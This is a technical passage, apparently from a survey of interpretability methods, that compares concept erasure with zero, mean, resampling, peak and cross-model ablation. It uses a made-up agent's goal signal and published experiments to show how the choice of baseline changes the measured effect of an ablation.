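Under another definition, based on information, a concept is absent if nobody can recover it from the activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise for linear classifiers, which predict a label from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It proves that the activations have the same mean for every label if, and only if, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss. A convex loss is one whose graph never bends downwards, and the usual training losses are convex.

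A linear classifier's average score on a class is its score at that class's mean. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the average score. So if all the classes share a mean, they also share an average score, and a classifier that always outputs that score does at least as well. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference improves on a constant guess.

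In the example above, directional ablation moves both means to (1, −1), and the affine correction moves both to (3, 1). Both edits therefore meet the condition, and a linear classifier can no longer tell whether the behaviour was present. The condition does not specify where the shared mean should be. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets it with the smallest possible change to the activations, on average, among affine edits. The formula is

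v′ = v − W⁺PW(v − μ)

where μ is the overall mean, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, this removes at most one direction after rescaling. An activation equal to μ does not change at all. If half the inputs have the behaviour, LEACE moves both class means to (4, 2), where α is 1.5.

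So LEACE has the same drawback as mean ablation of the goal signal, which left the made-up agent weakly pursuing its goal all the time. LEACE's target is the middle of normal operation, where the behaviour may be half present. Marshall and colleagues, who include LEACE's first author, tried LEACE in place of their own correction in preliminary experiments. It did not make the effect of their edit more uniform across prompts, and in many cases it made steering worse. They give no figures, and the halfway target is only one possible explanation.

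LEACE does less damage to language models than spectral attribute removal, an older method that ignores the mean. Belrose and colleagues used both to erase part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) at every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA-7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with the older method. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The older method did more damage in all seven models, although both methods make the concept unreadable to linear classifiers. Some of the extra damage may come from moving activations towards the origin, but the older method also ignores correlations between features, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

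Even the guarantee about information is narrower than it sounds. Suppose an activation is always 0 when a concept is absent. When the concept is present, it is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so the condition holds. But if the concept is present half the time, a cut-off at −0.5 would still classify 95% of cases correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the error rate is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about measures that rank inputs by score. Units with cut-offs are common in neural networks, and a single ReLU could pick out the −1s here. Belrose and colleagues themselves conjecture that it is not feasible in general to hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying much else.

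In one experiment, a behaviour partly survived erasure. LEACE was used to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the edited vectors. Means that are equal over all biographies can still differ among nurses or among surgeons, and a retrained classifier can use those differences.

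Readability is the wrong test for whether an agent has a goal. A classifier might be able to read the cheese's location from a maze agent's activations even if the agent had no interest in cheese. Conversely, if an experimenter fixed the made-up agent's goal signal at 6 on every input, no classifier could tell from the signal whether a target was in view, but the agent would pursue at full strength all the time.

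## Which inputs should the replacement come from?

An experimenter who uses mean or resampling ablation will accidentally fix a goal signal at its active value if the goal is active on every input in the reference distribution, the set of inputs that supplies the average or the resampled value. If the signal is 6 on all of them, the average and every random draw are also 6.

### What the reference inputs have in common

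According to Miller and colleagues, mean and resampling ablation delete the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve what is constant. Averaging over Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences therefore removed the particular name but kept the signal that a name comes next.

The difference is easiest to check in a network whose algorithm is known in advance. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, without training. One Tracr model reads a string and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. An attention head in the second layer needs each character's position, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. The third character is third in every string, so resampling this connection from another string changes nothing that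 the model uses, whereas setting the connection to zero destroys the position information.

Arthur Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the algorithm when they used this model in 2023 to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Their answer key listed the connections the model needs under zero ablation, but the three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, and they failed to recover the whole key. Miller and colleagues changed the key to the connections needed under resampling. They also adapted two of the methods to ablate single connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

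A small test on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, may involve the same effect. The post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* examines a feature that activates when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing one attention head's output reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but setting the output to its mean raised the activation by 7%. The post attributes the disagreement to zero ablation, because the head never outputs exactly zero in training. That may be right, but the mean came from the same 2,000 test sequences, all of which contained a repeated token. If the head signals repetition, its mean over those sequences would still carry that signal. Averaging over sequences without repetition would help distinguish the two explanations.

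### Three published circuits under different ablations

Miller and colleagues also repeated published tests of three circuits in trained models, varying how they did the ablation. In these tests, the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, the measure uses the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one:

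recovered = (gap with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (gap in the intact model) × 100%

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues resampled from the three-name sentences instead of averaging over them, the scores were systematically lower. The difference was statistically significant for ablating whole heads but not for ablating single connections. When they ablated connections instead of heads, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

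The score also rose steadily as more reference sentences went into the average. This is probably because an average over a few sentences still contains traces of their particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers. The overall score hid large differences between prompts, and for some prompts the recovered percentage was in the tens of thousands.

The second circuit is in a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. When Miller and colleagues ablated its connections, the circuit also did much better with averages than with resampled values.

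The largest change was in a circuit for sports facts in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. The prompt states that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asks for the sport of another famous player, who plays football, baseball or basketball. The score is the percentage of players for whom the model ranks the right sport highest among those three. Ablating the whole model gave roughly 33% with mean ablation, the same as guessing, and 0% with resampling. The circuit's own score, which was far higher under mean ablation, also fell to 0% under resampling.

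A model with no information about the player would do better than 0%. Miller and colleagues explain that every replacement came from a player of a different sport, so the ablated parts always supplied a wrong answer. If they had drawn the replacement players at random from three equally common sports, about a third would have played the right sport, and the fully ablated model would presumably have scored about 33% again. The zero therefore depends on how they paired the inputs as well as on resampling. The result also doesn't refute the original work on the circuit, because the researchers who found it wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found every part that the answer needs.

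The same thing could happen with a goal. If an experimenter always replaced an agent's target signal with one from a scene where the target was somewhere else, the agent might reach the real target less often than an agent with no interest in it, which would sometimes reach it by chance.

### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define a correct circuit, because "the ablation determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if the name-completion circuit should include the mechanism that detects that a name is needed, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects the name.

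In an online discussion of the work, one commenter argued that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, such as zero ablation for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The researchers agreed and said this was what they had meant. Fixing the prompts doesn't make the choice of ablation a matter of taste, though the slogan can suggest that it does. For example, an experimenter who wants to know what an agent would do without a goal can't use a replacement that leaves the goal active.

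Another comment pointed out that "mean ablation" needs a reference distribution to fully specify a method. Averaging over general web text should remove the signal that a name comes next as well as zero ablation does, because the next word there usually isn't a name. The researchers agreed and called their own wording imprecise.

A web-text average approximates zero for that signal, but not in general, because it still contains whatever the component outputs on all text. In LLaMA2-7B this includes the massive activations, so replacing them with their web-text average would probably leave the model working, whereas setting them to zero makes it collapse.

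Another question from the discussion is whether mean ablation is only a substitute for resampling that requires less computation. Let f(x, y) be the output when the intact part of the network processes the input x and the ablated part is fixed at y. The quantity of interest is arguably the average output over all possible replacements, E[f(x, y)], where E is the average over y. Mean ablation instead computes f(x, E[y]), the output for the average replacement. The two are equal if f is a linear function of y plus a constant, but in general they differ.

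The researchers replied that resampling takes no more compute, and that it biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The first reply is true of a single draw, but estimating the average output takes many draws. The second is also strongest for a single draw, because the wrong outputs from many independent draws vary and may partly cancel. They did not cancel in the sports test, because every replacement came from the wrong sport.

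### Goals that are always or rarely active

In the earlier made-up network, a target was in view on half of all inputs. Suppose instead that the goal is active on a fraction p of the reference inputs. The mean of the goal signal is then

2(1 − p) + 6p = 2 + 4p

After mean ablation, the pursuit unit computes ReLU(2 + 4p − 3) = ReLU(4p − 1) on every input. Under resampling, the agent pursues at its full strength of 3 with probability p and otherwise doesn't pursue. The table illustrates this arithmetic and doesn't report results from real networks.

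| p | Mean signal | Pursuit after mean ablation | Average pursuit under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The gap between the last two columns is the difference between f(x, E[y]) and E[f(x, y)]. It is largest at p = 0.25, where mean ablation stops the pursuit completely but resampling leaves it intact in a quarter of runs.

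The cut-off at 0.25 comes from the numbers in the example. In general, if the unit starts to respond at a threshold t, mean ablation stops the pursuit when

p ≤ (t − inactive value) / (active value − inactive value)

which here is (3 − 2)/(6 − 2). A network that responds to the slightest rise above the inactive value would continue to pursue weakly even if the goal were rare.

Mean ablation and resampling both work well when a goal is rarely active. With p = 0.01, mean ablation sets the signal to 2.04, almost exactly its value when the goal is inactive, and resampling gives 2 on 99% of runs. But the experimenter has to test the agent on inputs that activate the goal. On a random sample, the intact agent hardly ever pursues the goal, so removing it would barely change the agent's average behaviour.

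If the goal is always active, both ablations leave the agent unchanged. An experimenter who checked only for side effects, such as bumping into walls, would find none because nothing had been removed, and could mistake this for an unusually clean removal. An experimenter who also measured pursuit and found it unchanged would naturally but wrongly conclude that the component has nothing to do with the goal. Zero ablation would at least show that the component matters, although in this network it would also disrupt the agent's other actions.

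Directional ablation has the same problem if the direction is computed by subtracting the average activation without the goal from the average with it. If the goal is always active, there are no inputs from which to compute the average without it.

### Reference inputs without the goal

The obvious remedy is to average only over inputs on which the goal is inactive, such as the made-up network's scenes without a target. This can work even if the goal is active on most ordinary inputs, as long as the experimenter can find or construct some exceptions.

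Mean ablation can tolerate a few mistakes in selecting the inputs. Suppose the goal is active on a tenth of the inputs that the experimenter believes are free of it. The formula gives a mean of 2.4, which is still too low to cause pursuit, while resampling from the same set would cause full pursuit on a tenth of runs. Mean ablation is more tolerant here only because the threshold is somewhat above the inactive value.

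The harder problem is that choosing these inputs requires knowing when the goal is inactive. An experimenter can remove the cheese from a maze agent's environment, but it is much less clear which conversations would leave the goal inactive in a language model that might be trying to please its user. A lack of flattery is only weak evidence that the goal is inactive, because the goal may be active when there is no opportunity to flatter.

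The chosen inputs may also share other properties, which their average activation will then reflect. If all the scenes without a target also lacked corridors, their average activation could encode the absence of corridors. Paired inputs, as in counterfactual ablation, avoid this if they match the originals in everything except whether the goal is active.

### Activations from another model

If a goal is always active in a model, no input to that model can supply an activation with the goal inactive. Another model may lack the goal on the same inputs, so the replacement can come from that model instead. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching. It runs two models on one input and replaces an activation in one model with the corresponding activation from the other, whereas ordinary activation patching runs one model on two inputs. Because the replacement is still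 computed from the current input, it can preserve facts about the surroundings that the agent needs.

When the replacement activations come from a second model, the two models are usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), for instance, swaps activations one layer at a time between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, then measures how strongly the patched model prefers the approved answer. If fine-tuning created a goal, activations from the earlier version are a natural replacement.

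In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested this kind of removal on three language models and twelve fine-tuned behaviours. When a language model generates an answer, it accesses earlier tokens through stored vectors called keys and values. Loos and Eberle replaced the fine-tuned model's stored vectors with those the original model had computed for the same text, but kept the fine-tuned weights for generating the answer.

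One behaviour was always answering in German, even when the instructions were in English. This is a habit rather than a goal, but it too is active on every input, so resampling the stored vectors from another prompt would presumably leave it intact. Replacing the vectors with the original model's made the German answers disappear.

The method also mostly removed several other tendencies, including giving harmful answers learned from bad medical advice. It had less effect on learned skills, such as writing out the pronunciation of Georgian words. The text generally stayed coherent. However, in one task with a strict output format, 17% to 41% of answers degenerated into repetition when the replacement also covered the answer's own tokens.

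But the removal depended on how strongly the fine-tuning had changed the model. When Loos and Eberle repeated the German training on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, with steps ten times the usual size, 64% of answers remained German after the replacement. With steps twenty times the usual size, 86% did. They conclude that models trained this way rely less on the stored vectors for this behaviour. The replacement vectors came from a model without the habit, but the weights used to generate the answer could still produce it. Activations taken from another model can fail to remove a goal in the same way if the goal is partly in the weights that process them.

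Cross-model patching also assumes that a given activation means the same thing in both models, which identical behaviour does not guarantee. Setting a to 5 in the earlier unit, 2a + 3b − 10, gives 3b, but copying that 5 into a* in the rewritten equivalent, 2a* + 3b, gives 10 + 3b.

Models with a common origin are less likely to have this problem. Loos and Eberle used a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which adds a small trained correction to an otherwise unchanged model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) exchanged activations between base models and their fine-tuned versions to find out why fine-tuning changed the models' judgements, such as whether an AI wrote a text. Laubrock argues that the activations don't need to be translated between versions because the versions share pretrained weights.

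Laubrock also tested that assumption by joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. When almost all the layers came from one version, the hybrid should have judged texts much as that version did. Their judgments were compared using d′, which is 0 when a judge cannot tell two classes apart and rises as it separates them better. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's d′ was within 0.05 of the original's. A separate measure compared how the two versions arrange their activations. These checks are useful, but as Laubrock notes, a hybrid can still fall outside the range of both models. If that happened in a goal-removal experiment, the experimenter would have to consider that the replacement itself had caused an effect.

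Moving activations between models of different sizes requires an explicit translation. *Patchscopes* (2024) used a learned affine map to carry activations into a larger model of the same family. The larger model's top prediction was correct in up to 70% of cases for the Vicuna models and 80% for the Pythia models. This accuracy is good enough for reading information out of a model, but the errors are so common that an experimenter could not easily tell a missing goal from a bad translation.

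Even between closely related models, the experimenter has to decide how much to copy. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied parts of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model, which had 36.3% accuracy. Copying the coordinates in certain planes of activation space (Fourier planes) raised accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying a low-dimensional difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%, and 16 directions of difference were enough to recover about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This suggests comparing the two models' activations before deciding which directions to replace. The experiment added an ability to the base model, however, so it does not establish that copying from the base model into the fine-tuned one would remove an ability.

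The other model must also lack the goal. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may activate behaviour that the base model can already express. If so, the behaviour was dormant in the model that supplies the earlier activations. But a goal that formed during the original training could be active in both versions, and patching between them would then preserve it. If an agent learned to navigate and to pursue its target in the same training run, there may be no earlier version that could navigate without pursuing the target.

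## How far does each replacement push a network off-distribution?

An internal state is off-distribution if ordinary inputs do not produce it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, treat this as a problem with ablation in general, because a replacement can create a combination of activations that no input would produce and that training has not prepared the network to respond to sensibly. How far a replacement pushes the network off-distribution depends on the new value and on the activations around it.

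### Zeros, means and peaks

Zero can be a very unusual value for an activation or a very common one. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, zero is about 18 standard deviations below the mean. But in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that most neurons in attention heads have activations spread symmetrically around zero. For these neurons, zero is a common value and almost the same as the mean.

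A minority of neurons do not follow this pattern. One neuron in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, has two peaks, and neither is at zero. The mean of such a neuron can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron rarely takes. The goal signal in the made-up network is an extreme case, because it is always 2 or 6 and never equals its mean of 4.

Pochinkov and colleagues propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value over a dataset. They find this value by sorting the activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin. Their working hypothesis is that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing it responds to. If so, replacing its activation with any constant does the same damage by removing information, but constants further from the default do more damage by disturbing later layers.

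To test this, they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in three language models and the image classifier ViT. The table gives the percentage of correct top predictions.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
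| Resampling, best version | 29.90 | 27.01 | 24.83 | 39.29 |

Peak ablation has a small but unstable lead in the language models. With 90% of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa scored 11.20% under zero ablation and 6.37% under peak ablation. In ViT, the three constants do not differ significantly. The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about resampling as researchers normally do it, because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels instead of ordinary inputs.

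Peak ablation would be risky for removing a goal. If the made-up agent's goal is active on fewer than half of the reference inputs, the peak is 2 and the agent stops pursuing it. If the goal is active on more than half, the peak is 6 and the agent always pursues it at full strength. Peak ablation can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Suppose exactly one of three neurons is on for any input, and each is on a third of the time. Each neuron's most common value is "off", so peak ablation switches off all three.

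### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Resampling avoids unnatural values for the component itself. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, consider it probably the most principled choice, because each replacement comes from a real run and so is more likely to preserve features such as very large activations. But the rest of the network still processes the original input. If a maze agent's cheese channels receive a location from another maze, they may encode cheese where other channels encode a wall.

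Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that mixing two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a network has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two of these states, c + u and c + v, where u and v are vectors no longer than r. An experimenter copies the first coordinate of c + u into c + v and leaves the second coordinate alone. The result is

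c + (u₁, v₂), at a distance of √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original states are on the edge of the disc. The combined state c + (r, r) is r√2 ≈ 1.41r from the centre, so it is outside the disc even though each of its coordinates is natural. Many other pairs give a combined state inside the disc, but some always give one outside it.

The proof extends to any number of activations. If each value in a combination occurs in some natural state, we can build the combination by starting from a state that has the first value, copying in the second from a state that has it, and continuing until every value is in place. So if copying never leaves the natural region, every such combination must be natural. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes aligned with the coordinates contain every such combination. Activations computed from the same input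 are usually correlated, so a real network's natural states are unlikely to form such a box.

Mean ablation does better on the disc. If the states are spread evenly, the mean of the first coordinate is at the centre, and replacing u₁ with 0 gives c + (0, v₂), which is never outside the disc. With two separate clusters, the mean can be worse than a resampled value because it may lie in the gap between them. The result of zero ablation depends on where the disc is relative to the origin. So no baseline is always closest to natural states.

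Grant and colleagues also measured how far three existing methods move activations in Llama language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two classes' average activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of features, and the experimenter substitutes the rebuilt version.
- Distributed alignment search learns which subspace carries a variable, then copies that part of the activation from another run.

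Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match another set. For all three methods they tested, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They did not compare zero, mean and resampling ablation, so their measurements do not rank these ablations. They caution that divergence alone does not invalidate a method's conclusions.

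### Harmless changes and hidden pathways

Some unnatural changes have no effect on later layers. The unit that computes 2a + 3b − 10 gives the same result if a rises by 3 and b falls by 2, because 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0. Changes that a layer's weights cancel in this way are in the layer's null space. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of an activation, replacing 4 with 1 is harmless even if 1 never occurs alongside the other activations. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. Changing a and b together would not affect a claim about the unit's output, but it could mislead a researcher who wanted to know how much a contributes by itself.

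Other changes activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but affects behaviour after an intervention. The made-up agent's disruptive unit is an example. A hidden pathway can also produce exactly the behaviour that the experimenter expects, as a small network constructed by Grant and colleagues shows. It takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

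- U₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- U₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- U₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between these averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | Answer |
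|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit changes both outputs to A, but the edited B1 produces A entirely through U₃, which is inactive in all four natural states. The edit therefore does not establish that the added vector is how the network represents A. The closest point to the edited state on the line between A1 and A2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are inactive and the network outputs B. This point is also the mean of A1 and A2, so replacing an activation with the average for class A would not make this network output A.

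A hidden pathway can also affect behaviour only in contexts that nobody has tested. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number k that depends on the context. The highest of these scores decides the answer, with ties going to A over B:

- A scores U₁ + U₂ + 0.5U₃
- B scores 0.25
- C scores U₃ + k − 1

In natural states U₃ is 0, so C can win only if k exceeds 1.25. In the edited B1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5, so C wins when k exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested the edit only at k = 0 would always see the expected A, but at k = 1 the edited network answers C, which the intact network never does at that value. Similarly, an agent with an ablated goal signal could behave normally in every maze an experimenter tries but strangely in others.

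### Training interventions to stay close

Methods such as distributed alignment search learn which subspace to edit, and their training normally rewards only edits that produce the intended output. Grant and colleagues propose adding a counterfactual latent loss, which penalises the distance between the edited activation and an average of natural activations that already have the intended properties.

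In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the edits less successful. In an artificial ten-class task, training with a version of the penalty in place of the usual reward reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate stayed above 99%. Reducing divergence also seems useful in itself, since across 30 training runs, edits that diverged more during training were less successful on classes outside the training set.

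Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. It also penalises harmless divergence, and they have no general method for telling which divergence is harmful. The penalty's target is an average, which is another weakness. The four-number network classifies the average of the natural A states as B, so moving an edit closer to that average could defeat the edit's purpose. Using the penalty to remove a goal would also require natural activations in which the goal is inactive.

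Their appendix suggests a more direct check. The experimenter finds the natural states nearest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and isolates the part of the edit that lies off the surface. The experimenter then adds that part to many natural states and checks whether the output changes. If the output never changes, that part is probably harmless, though it could still have an effect in an untested context.

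### When later components compensate

Ablating a component can change what later components do in a way that hides its importance, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw it in the name-completion task, where ablating the heads that copy the right name caused "backup" heads to copy it instead.

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They resampled the output of one attention layer at a time from 15 other prompts and averaged the effects. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, the random removal of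 parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

Reduced opposition also explains part of the repair in the name-completion task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and attributed 39% of the repair to two heads that normally work against them.

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary training text, mainly with resampling. They compared the total change in the correct next word's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds directly to that score. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair partly made up for ablating many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it was larger than the direct effect removed, so the ablation improved the prediction.

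Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream and reduces the scale to S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else in the network responds, the change in a word's score is

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

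Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this a rough indication.

The size of this side effect can depend on the baseline. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of words where the head contributed most. The scale fell on 100% of these words under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though the head had contributed positively to it. But for one head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

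Repair can also come from a later neuron that partly cancels the head's output. If the head adds x and the neuron responds by adding −0.7x, together they add 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda had assumed that models had a dedicated mechanism for self-repair, but came to think that many cases might be by-products of pushing the network off-distribution. Ahmad and colleagues also explain apparent repair without such a mechanism.

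An ablation can also have no effect because the same information is available elsewhere. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports a confidence signal in Magistral, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The signal appears at the line break after the answer. Swapping it between questions changed the model's stated confidence, but mean ablation at that position had no more effect than at a control position. The researchers attribute this to the written reasoning also carrying the signal. A model could likewise keep a goal after one representation of it is ablated.

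Another study from 2026, *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, examines how models recover from corrupted inputs and tests whether the recovery depends on particular heads. It makes four, six or all eight heads in a layer attend equally to the current token and every earlier one. The study calls this mean ablation, but each head averages over the current text rather than over a set of reference inputs.

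### What a distance check can show

The simplest checks compare an edited activation vector h′ with the original h:

- Cosine similarity, (h · h′)/(|h| |h′|), compares their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- The norm ratio, |h′|/|h|, compares their lengths.

Kumaran and colleagues used cosine similarity and norm ratio to check their edits in Gemma 3 27B, including mean ablation. Cosine similarities were above 0.99, and norm ratios were between 0.91 and 1.10. They compared these with natural differences between questions, where the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for norm ratio. They concluded that the edits stayed within the natural range.

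Cosine similarity is a weak check here. Activations from different questions point in nearly the same direction, so replacing one with another would usually give a similarity above 0.997. A value of 0.99 would be below this natural range, so the stated bound does not establish the conclusion. Cosine similarity can also miss important changes when a vector contains a large constant. If an activation vector is (2557, 2) and the second number is a goal signal, changing it to 6 switches the goal on but leaves the similarity above 0.99999.

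Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence from a control position, the token just after the line break. They corrupted the answer, then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Before restoration, the activations at both positions had a similarity of 0.999 to the originals. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. A general disturbance would probably have affected both positions, so this supports their claim that the line break carries confidence. It doesn't show that mean ablation removes confidence cleanly, because they averaged over equal numbers of high- and low-confidence answers, and that mean may represent medium confidence.

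The earth mover's distance compares whole sets of activations, but the result depends on which natural states are in the comparison set. The table gives the distances for the made-up agent's goal signal, which is naturally 2 in half of the scenes and 6 in the other half.

| Replacement | Distance from all natural scenes | Distance from scenes without a target |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
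| Resampling | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed at 2, goal inactive | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed at 6, goal active | 2 | 4 |

When the comparison is with all natural scenes, resampling gets a perfect score even though the agent still pursues the target at full strength half the time. Switching the goal off permanently scores no better than switching it on permanently. Comparing only with scenes that have no target identifies the right value, but requires the experimenter to know when the goal is inactive. Zero, mean and resampling ablation still tie under this comparison, although they make the agent behave very differently.

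Measuring only the ablated component also misses contradictions between it and the rest of the network. Suppose another activation is 1 when a target is in view and 0 otherwise. In natural scenes, the goal signal and this activation form the pairs (2, 0) and (6, 1), but resampling the goal signal also produces (6, 0) and (2, 1), each on a quarter of runs. The earth mover's distance from all natural scenes is then 0.5 for the pairs but still 0 for the goal signal alone.

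## How much do measured effects depend on the baseline?

Ablating a component can lower a network's performance in two ways. The network may lose information it needed, which Li and Janson call deletion, or the replacement may introduce misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed, so an ablation can have a large effect even if the component did little.

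Li and Janson illustrate how much the measured effect can depend on the baseline with a classifier that has only two possible inputs, x and x′, and uses one component to tell them apart. The intact classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the experimenter deletes the component's information and the classifier handles its absence sensibly, each label gets a probability of 0.5. If the experimenter instead spoofs the information, by replacing the activation on x with the activation on x′, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1. When the loss is −log of the correct label's probability, deletion raises it from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.69, and spoofing makes it infinite.

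Spoofing can make the network process its input as if it were a different one, as when the maze agent heads for a location from another maze. It can also conflict with what the rest of the network has computed, which may produce internal states unlike any in training. But spoofing can occur without pushing the network off-distribution, if the replacement produces what looks like an ordinary run on some other input. An off-distribution change may also fail to spoof the network, because it may not affect later layers.

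### The constant that does the least damage

A total ablation replaces a component's value with one that doesn't depend on the input, so it deletes everything the component conveys about the input. Li and Janson argue that if two total ablations of the same component do different amounts of damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation therefore uses the constant that does the least damage.

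Let M(x) be the intact model's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output with the component fixed at a. The average loss from using the constant a is

ℓ(a) = E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where L measures how far apart two outputs are and E is the average over inputs. The optimal constant, a*, is the one with the smallest ℓ(a).

The proof that no total ablation has a smaller loss is short. A total ablation draws a replacement A without regard to the input. Consider only the runs in which A equals some particular value a. Their inputs are an ordinary sample, so their average loss is ℓ(a). The loss over all runs is therefore the average of ℓ(A) over the draws. Since ℓ(A) is never below ℓ(a*), its average isn't either:

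E[ℓ(A)] ≥ ℓ(a*)

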